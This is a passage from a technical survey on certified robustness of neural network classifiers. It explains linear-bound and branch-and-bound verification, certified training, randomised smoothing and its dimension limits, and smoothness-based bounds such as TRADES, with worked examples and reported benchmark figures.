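$$m \ge (x_1+x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1-x_2+0.1) - 0.5 = 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.575.$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at the lower corner of the box, (0.4, 0.3), where it equals 0.05. Because this minimum is above zero, the prediction is now certified.

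The best-known method of this type is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It carries linear bounds through deep networks, choosing the bounding lines for each neuron to suit that neuron's interval. It also handles curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. CROWN produces a certified lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial change.

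### Complete verification

The linear bound of 0.05 is still below the true minimum of 0.1, and such a gap can prevent a proof. If the network subtracted 0.57 at the end instead of 0.5, the true minimum would be 0.03 and the linear bound −0.02, so the prediction would be robust but CROWN would fail to prove it. A verifier that can fail in this way is called incomplete. Its proofs are valid, but when it finds none, we don't know whether the prediction is robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or an adversarial example.

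Branch and bound achieves this by splitting the problem wherever a bound is too loose. In the modified example, the unstable ReLU has two cases:

- If a₂ is positive or zero, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, and m = 2x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.03.
- If a₂ is negative, then h₂ = 0, and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.13.

Every allowed input falls under one of these cases and m is positive in both, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound fails, it splits the problem on an unstable ReLU and computes a bound for each half. It drops the branches it has proved and keeps splitting the others.

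With n unstable ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ branches, and a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Asking whether an adversarial example exists is a question of this form. A proposed example is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

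Their proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a condition:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This gives 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds the results for all n conditions. Its value is n exactly when every condition holds, so deciding whether any input produces n means solving the 3-SAT problem. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

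Katz and colleagues also built a complete verifier, Reluplex, on top of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a simpler solver, which treats each ReLU as an either-or choice, may try every combination. Reluplex lets ReLUs be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them one at a time, and splits only those that keep needing repair. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound.

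The test case was a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. The verifier often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs, but running times still rose steeply with the size of the allowed change. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Image classifiers can have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, so researchers set a time limit, typically ten minutes per image, and count any undecided image as not certified, even though a complete verifier might have proved it robust with more time.

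### Training a network for its proof

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack but does little to make it easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network trained against PGD kept an accuracy of 73.3% under AutoAttack, but a modern branch-and-bound verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 test images it tried. The network trained to be certifiable had a slightly lower accuracy under attack, 70.7%, and a certified accuracy of 64.4% on those 500 images.

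Whether a verifier finishes in time depends on how narrow the boxes are and how many ReLUs are unstable. PGD training does not optimize for narrow boxes or few unstable ReLUs, so the 1.2% is not evidence that the other network is fragile.

Certified training builds the bound into the loss. In the version by Gowal and colleagues, IBP gives a lower and an upper limit for each class score. The loss is then computed with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. This gives an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so reducing it far enough guarantees robustness on the training images. Such training is unstable if it starts at full strength, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ordinary training at ε = 0, then slowly increase ε and the weight given to this bound.

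Training adjusts the weights until the crude IBP bound is nearly exact. For a network trained in this way at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP left 68.4% of test images uncertified. A procedure based on an exact solver, which needs far more computation, reduced this only to 68.0%. On an ordinary network, IBP would have certified almost no test images.

Surprisingly, training methods based on IBP, the loosest bound, have usually done better in practice than methods based on tighter linear relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, repeat an explanation from earlier work, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For instance, a tiny change in a weight can switch which line a method uses to bound a neuron, which makes the loss jump.

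Pure IBP training has a serious cost of its own, because narrow boxes leave the network less freedom to fit the data, and its accuracy on unaltered images suffers. The best recent methods for ReLU networks therefore mix the two losses, for example as

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

These two losses are lower and upper bounds on the true worst-case loss, and α sets where the mixture falls between them. The mixture itself is no longer a bound, but the guarantee still holds because a separate verifier checks the trained network, and its proof doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen.

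Two papers from 2026 train a student network to imitate a teacher of the same architecture while keeping the boxes narrow. The teacher, trained against PGD, is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values just before the final layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about a percentage point, and certified accuracy hardly changed.

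Melis and colleagues transfer the teacher's class probabilities instead. They train the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image, and use a separate IBP term to make the student verifiable. In a direct comparison, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher than with a feature-based objective. These gains are modest but useful, and they suggest that part of the accuracy lost in certified training can be recovered and that a good teacher needn't be verifiable itself.

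### What convex relaxations cannot prove

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that better training can't make IBP sufficient in full generality. For any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, whatever its depth and shape, there is a valid robustness requirement that IBP can't prove.

There is a more concrete result for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, that must each be proved robust out to a radius α of at most 1. IBP cannot certify 2/α + 5 or more such points (with 2/α rounded up) for any of these networks. At α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these points, so the obstacle is the method of proof.

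Earlier work had shown that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function, so this does not rule out interval bound propagation (IBP).

The theorem rules out proving all true requirements together, including those that reach almost to the decision boundary, but it still allows useful certificates at smaller radii.

Linear bounds have a different limit. CROWN and similar methods replace each unstable ReLU separately, and no convex method that does this can be tighter than the triangle. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls this the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. The barrier applies to the modified example above, where the linear bound of −0.02 already used the exact upper edge of the triangle, so no other choice of lines would have certified the prediction.

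Multi-neuron relaxations overcome the barrier by enclosing several neurons of a layer in one joint convex region. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that layer-by-layer relaxations remain incomplete, however many neurons of a layer they cover together, because a convex region must include every point between any two points it contains. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. One of the two values is always zero. The reachable points include (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex region around them also contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. If the next layer computes the smaller of the two values, the true output is always 0, but the relaxation must allow 0.5.

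Branch and bound avoids all of these limits because splitting on the sign of x separates the two cases, but it takes longer to run. It is less clear whether ReLU networks can be both accurate and certifiable at larger ℓ∞ budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the teachers hardly helped, Lipschitz-based networks do better, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget.

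## What can be proved by adding random noise?

Computing interval bounds or a Lipschitz constant requires the network's weights and usually an architecture chosen for the purpose, but randomised smoothing requires neither. It adds random noise to the input many times, records the predicted class each time and returns the most common one. If one class wins clearly enough, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the returned class.

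### From privacy to robustness

The idea came from research on privacy. A program that answers questions about a database is differentially private if it randomises its answers enough that altering one record barely changes the probability of any answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds a layer of random noise to a network, either at the input or further in, and averages the class scores over many runs.

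With suitable noise, no allowed change can multiply or divide an average score by more than some factor, say 1.5. If the average scores are 0.60 for the top class and 0.25 for the runner-up, an attacker can lower the first to no less than 0.40 and raise the second to no more than 0.375, so the top class stays ahead. Gaussian noise adds a small extra term to these limits. This method was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet network, but the radii it proved were smaller than necessary.

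### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

so every colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and f̄ returns the class that f is most likely to predict. Write p_A for the probability of that class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Then f̄ gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

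$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.9, so p_B is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, a little more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier f. Suppose we know that f assigns 90% of an image's noisy copies to class A and the rest to class B, but not which 90%. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, the points assigned to A are those that lose the most probability. How much a point gains or loses depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst f, called a half-space, therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular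 to δ, with B on the side the cloud moves towards and A on the other.

For A to receive 90% of the original cloud, the boundary must lie 1.28σ = 0.64 from the image. If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards it, A still gets 61% of the votes. At 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied.

Because f might be this half-space, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For linear classifiers, the radius is exact. In the earlier linear example, the boundary was 0.7 from the point (1, 1). With σ = 0.5, the probability of class A at that point is Φ(0.7/0.5) = 0.919, and the formula returns 0.7.

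Smoothing gives an unusual Lipschitz certificate. As Cohen and colleagues note, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input, whatever the network. This constant comes from the noise instead of the weights, so loose bounds on individual layers don't affect it.

### From samples to a certificate

For a deep network, p_A has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

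1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears. Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had won by luck.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Take one minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

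If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies go to the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.900, which gives the radius of 0.64 again.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, p_A might be slightly below 1. With an error rate of α, the lower bound is then α^(1/n), because a class with a smaller probability would have less than an α chance of being predicted for all n copies. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. So no image can get a radius above about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

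To certify larger changes one therefore needs more noise, which makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194. A network trained only on clean images classifies such noisy ones poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The theorem holds without such training, but p_A may then be too low to give a useful radius.

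### What the certificate covers, and what it costs

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may be as fragile as before, and the proof doesn't cover running it once on each image without noise or voting. The guarantee is also statistical. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such high-probability certificates with the exact ones from interval bounds. At α = 0.001, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, which seems minor next to the other limitations.

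A deployed system has to estimate the vote too, usually from fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary test images when it used 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker's change slightly shorter than R may bring two classes close to a tie, and the system will then often decline to answer. The certificate makes a wrong answer unlikely but doesn't prevent refusals, which may matter to someone who depends on getting an answer.

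Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so the 500 test pictures needed about 15 hours. Predicting a class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The runs are independent, so more hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by calculating how the noise affects a locally linear approximation of the network. A guarantee calculated this way applies to the network itself only if the approximation error is also bounded.

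### Denoising before classifying

Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) used this design to certify existing classifiers without retraining them, but it needed a specially trained denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures.

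The two kinds of noise first have to match. At step t, a diffusion model expects a picture scaled by √α_t plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. Carlini and colleagues therefore pick the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiply the noisy picture by √α_t and pass it to the model. For σ = 0.5, on the model's own pixel scale, this is the step at which α_t = 0.8. They ask for the clean picture in a single pass, although image generators usually take many small steps. This is faster, and it also made the classifier more accurate. They suggest that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original.

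On ImageNet they certified 71.1% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 33% for the earlier denoiser. At a radius of 3 they certified only 13.1%, while the best earlier method, which trained its classifier to handle noise, reached 23.4%. Part of the gain comes from better classifiers and from extra training data that most of the earlier methods didn't use. Still, the results show that certified accuracy can improve as ordinary models improve. If the denoiser invents a misleading detail, the vote may go to the wrong class or end in abstention, but the proof remains valid.

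### Adaptive smoothing and hybrids

Another way to gain accuracy is to fit the noise to each image, for instance by adding less of it around the object. Done carelessly, this invalidates the proof, because an attacker who alters the image also alters the noise. Adaptive randomised smoothing, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by accounting for every step that uses the image. A first noisy copy might determine where the object is, and a second noisy copy, made with that knowledge, goes to the classifier. By the composition rules of differential privacy, the pair is equivalent to one copy with noise σ, where

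$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

Two steps with noise of 0.71 each therefore give the same radius as a single step with noise of 0.5. Adapting requires this extra noise in each step, so the method helps only if the first step produces useful information.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with Lipschitz layers in a design called HyCAS. Its convolutions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and random filters and masks inside the network add further noise. A final rescaling is meant to keep the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to at most 2. HyCAS has two certificates. The first is the usual one for the vote under input noise. The second applies to the scores averaged over the internal noise alone, and its radius is a quarter of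 the margin.

The algorithm returns whichever answer has the larger radius, but that radius is not necessarily valid for the combination, even if each radius is valid for its own classifier. Suppose the vote gives "cat" with a radius of 0.5 and the averaged scores give "dog" with a radius of 0.3. The system answers "cat" and reports 0.5. But a change of only 0.25 could reduce the first radius to 0.25 and raise the second to 0.55, and the system would then answer "dog".

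There are also reasons to treat the reported gains with caution. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, Dhar and colleagues report certified accuracies of 53.9% for HyCAS, 50.3% for adaptive smoothing and 36.8% for plain smoothing. But they report 0% for plain smoothing at σ = 0.25 and the same radius, where Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%. Dhar and colleagues also report 26.7% for adaptive smoothing at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 1.5, although 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 0.95 at that noise level. The best HyCAS result at a radius of 0.5 is 55.6%, well below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reached in 2022 with extra data. HyCAS also takes about fifteen times as long to run as the ordinary network.

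### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d colour values at once, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. For R = 0.64, that is about 3/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step, on an ImageNet picture.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Uniform noise works well for ℓ1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used it to certify 59% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for the previous best method. Three papers from 2020 reported largely negative results for ℓ∞.

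*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. A base classifier could add up all the colour values and predict B if the total is high enough. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the total varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the same direction shifts the total by εd. This shift matches the noise once ε is about σ/√d. The same holds for any independent noise, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. With d = 3,072, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the prediction changes at an ε of about 3/255, exactly where the Gaussian certificate ends.

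Kumar and colleagues prove that noise drawn uniformly from a cube does worse, even though the ℓ∞ limit is itself a cube. If a cube with sides of length 2b moves by ε along every axis, the share that still overlaps its old position is (1 − ε/2b)^d, which shrinks very quickly as the dimension d grows. The largest radius one can certify for all classifiers is below 2b/d, which has d in the denominator in place of √d.

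Noise that is correlated between pixels can't do much better. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that a noise distribution protects every base classifier only if no classifier can tell the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed attack. Hiding every ℓ∞ shift requires a variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. The ℓ∞ radius found by dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can guarantee.

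The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, σ would have to be 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. With p_A = 0.9, σ would have to be about 4.7.

Larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which cancels the growth in √d. Higher resolution alone need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius, but it doesn't enlarge a small one.

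The barrier does not extend to ℓ2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 certified radius with a factor of 5/√d and concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension, which is above the limit that sampling already imposes.

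The most general result, from Yang and colleagues, covers every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input, provided the certificate uses only the class probabilities. More information about the base classifier might help by ruling out fragile classifiers, such as one that sums all the pixels. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that obtained larger radii by also measuring how fast the class probabilities change as the input changes.

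The barrier also matters less if the attacker controls few inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic from numerical features such as packet sizes. A remote attacker can directly set only 14 to 27 of these features, so Li adds noise only to those, before converting the numbers to text. This keeps √d to at most 5.2. On two of three datasets, 55% to 100% of samples had a radius large enough to cover an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 in each of those features. The number of noisy copies was a tighter constraint. Each copy needs a run of a language model, so Li used 200 per input, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ.

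## What do smoothness results about the training loss prove?

The certificates described so far apply to the class a trained model predicts. Other theorems concern the training loss, and researchers often cite them as the theory behind a defence. Many of them involve smoothness, a bound on how fast a function's gradient changes. These theorems support three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What varies | What follows for an attacked model |
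|---|---|---|
| The loss is smooth in the input | The image, with the weights fixed | A limit on how far an attack can raise the loss, if we know the size of the bound |
| The adversarial loss is smooth in the weights | The weights, with a new worst-case attack each time | Steadier training, but no limit on any attack |
| Training converges | The number of training steps | The weights settle where the training loss is locally flat, though it may still be high there |

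### A loss that is flat at the image and steep nearby

Suppose an image consists of a single number, which an attacker may change by δ, up to ε = 0.1 in either direction. The loss is

$$\ell(\delta) = 0.1 + 1000\cdot\max(0,\;|\delta|-0.05)^2 .$$

With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the prediction is wrong when the loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half. Here the loss stays at 0.1 until δ reaches 0.05, passes 0.69 at about 0.074 and reaches 2.6 at the edge of the budget.

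The gradient and every higher derivative of the loss are zero at the image itself. FGSM relies on the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged and finds no adversarial example. Random noise would usually fail too, because about 74% of the allowed changes leave the prediction correct.

This loss is still smooth in the input, because its gradient changes by at most 2,000 per unit of change in the input. When the gradient is zero at the image, a loss with smoothness constant L can rise by at most Lε²/2 under a perturbation of size ε, which is 10 here. This bound rules out a wrong prediction only if L is below about 119. A theorem that assumes only that L is finite therefore also applies to this fragile model.

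### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, bounded the effect of an attack by comparing the loss with a straight-line prediction from its gradient. For every allowed change δ,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| + D(\varepsilon,x),$$

where D is the worst deviation from that prediction:

$$D(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big| .$$

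The proof is to add and subtract δ·∇ℓ on the left, then apply the triangle inequality. In the flat example, the gradient term is zero and D is 2.5, which equals the rise in the loss.

The inequality holds for any differentiable loss, but D is a maximum over every perturbation the attacker may use, and computing it is generally about as hard as finding the worst attack. Qin and colleagues estimate D with gradient steps from a random starting point, which can give a value that is too low but never one that is too high. With this estimate in place of D, the right-hand side is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. In the flat example, half of all random starting points lie in the flat part, where the search doesn't move and returns a deviation of zero.

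The idea works well as a training method. Qin and colleagues add both terms of the bound to the ordinary loss, which penalises networks whose loss is steep or curved around the training images. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, their network kept 47.0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Training needed two gradient steps per image instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36.

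An earlier method, CURE, reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, mainly along the direction of the gradient, where curvature tends to be highest. In Qin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CURE reached 45.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 52.8% for their own method.

These figures are empirical, but local linearity makes them more believable. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, a few gradient steps find nearly the worst change to the input, so stronger attacks can do little more damage. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points for their network and by 5.6 for an adversarially trained one.

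### A price on distance

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) found a case in which gradient steps provably solve the inner maximum. Their attacker may move any input, as long as the average squared distance moved is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker could move every input by 0.1, or move one input in a hundred by 1 and leave the others alone. The altered data form a new distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ρ from the original. Here, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

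Finding the worst such distribution directly is intractable for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the fixed budget with a price γ on squared distance. For an original input x₀, the attacker looks for

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0) = \max_{x}\big[\ell(x) - \gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2\big].$$

If the loss is smooth in the input with constant L, it can curve upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty curves downwards by 2γ in every direction. Once 2γ exceeds L, the whole expression is concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient steps reach.

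The definition of φ_γ implies that ℓ(x) ≤ φ_γ(x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖² for every x. Averaging this over the data gives

$$\text{worst average loss within } \rho \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \text{average of } \phi_\gamma .$$

This bound needs no further correction on a fixed set of test inputs. To cover new data from the same source, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical term that shrinks as the training set grows. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses.

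The bound is useful only for small changes. In the flat example, L is 2,000, so γ must be at least 1,000. At γ = 1,500, the peak is at the image itself and φ_γ is 0.1. The loss at distance r is then at most 0.1 + 1500r², which stays below 0.69 up to about r = 0.02. This certificate is valid, but the prediction actually holds out to r = 0.074. Covering a larger distance requires a smaller γ. A useful bound at r = 0.1 would need γ below about 59, and the problem is no longer concave at that value.

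A certificate also requires knowing L. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking it approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training point. In the flat example, the second derivative at the image is zero, so the check would accept any penalty, such as γ = 50. A search that started at the image would stay there and return a bound of 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.6 at the edge of the budget, where the true loss is 2.6. A valid certificate requires a bound on the curvature everywhere the attacker can go.

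In their main experiment on handwritten digits, the penalised problem was concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty weight to train against larger changes, the problem was not concave for more than 10% of the images, and they describe their method in that range as another heuristic. The theory also requires smooth activation functions. A ReLU has a corner where its gradient jumps, so no finite L exists for an ordinary ReLU network. The proof also doesn't apply to a squared ℓ∞ distance, which doesn't curve in every direction.

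Finally, the main result bounds the average loss, which can limit the error rate because every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.69. A bound of 0.7 is too high to limit the error rate, but if the worst average loss is at most 0.07, no more than about 10% of the attacked inputs can be misclassified, though the average alone doesn't show which ones.

### The TRADES bound

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's robust error rate into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Adversarial training treats the two together, whereas the paper's training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each and a setting λ that balances them.

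Their theorem covers classifiers with two classes, where the sign of a single score f(x) gives the prediction. It holds for a range of losses and is simplest for the hinge loss, h(a) = max(0, 1 − a):

$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big(R_h - R^*_h\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} h\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

R_rob is the robust error, and R_h is the average hinge loss on unaltered inputs. The starred quantities are the lowest natural error and the lowest hinge loss that any classifier could reach on the data.

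The last term measures whether an attacker can flip the score's sign. For example, suppose λ = 1 and an input has a score of 2. If the attacker can only lower the score to 1, the product is 2 and h is 0. If the attacker can lower it to −1, the product is −2 and h is 3. Any flip makes the product zero or less and h at least 1, so the average of this term is at least the share of inputs that an attacker can flip. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions and classifiers.

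The training method departs from the theorem in two ways, both of which the paper calls heuristics. It replaces the two-class loss with a multi-class loss, and it approximates the maximum with a PGD search. If the search misses the worst x′, the last term is too low and the inequality may fail. In the paper's check of the bound on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides differed by less than 0.007, but this check has the same weakness because it also used PGD to find the worst case.

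On CIFAR-10, TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, against 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Qin and colleagues attacked the published TRADES network with a stronger method and measured 52.6%. This was still better than the 44.5% they measured for adversarial training, so the advantage of TRADES was real even though the original figure was too high.

The gap is much larger in some training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds.

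| Run | Unaltered images | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is the more robust of the two under the usual PGD test, but only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did far more damage than PGD, a sign of gradient masking. Seven of ten runs were unstable with these settings, but none of ten were when the weight on the robustness term was doubled. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the gradient search used in training. The TRADES theorem can't distinguish the two runs because it assumes that the true maximum has been found.

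### Smoothness in the weights

Adversarial training follows the gradient of a worst-case loss, and taking the worst case can create corners. Suppose the loss is θδ, where θ is a single weight and the attacker chooses δ between −0.1 and 0.1. For any fixed δ, the loss is a straight line in θ. The worst case is 0.1|θ|, whose gradient jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 as θ passes zero, because the best attack switches from δ = −0.1 to δ = 0.1.

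Zhong and colleagues, in their study of sparse attacks, analyse this for whole networks. They assume that the class scores, and the gradients of those scores with respect to the weights, change at a bounded rate when either the weights or the input change. Under these assumptions the adversarial loss is Lipschitz in the weights, so a small update can't make it jump. Its gradient can jump, however. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ with worst-case changes δ₁ and δ₂, the gradients differ by at most

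$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + C,$$

where A, B and C are constants. The last two terms need not vanish when the weights are nearly equal.

The middle term can be far larger for sparse attacks. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, two allowed changes can be at most 1.0 apart in ℓ2 distance for an ℓ2 attack and about 3.5 apart for an ℓ∞ attack. A sparse attacker who may rewrite any 360 colour values can pick entirely different values for each change, so the two changes can be up to about 27 apart. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that large jumps occur. Better evidence for them is that accuracy fluctuated widely during Zhong and colleagues' training runs.

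Zhong and colleagues respond with softer labels and a TRADES-like loss, which they prove make the adversarial loss smoother. The proof is about how steadily gradient descent can train the network. It doesn't limit what an attacker can do to the trained network, so their evidence for robustness is measured accuracy.

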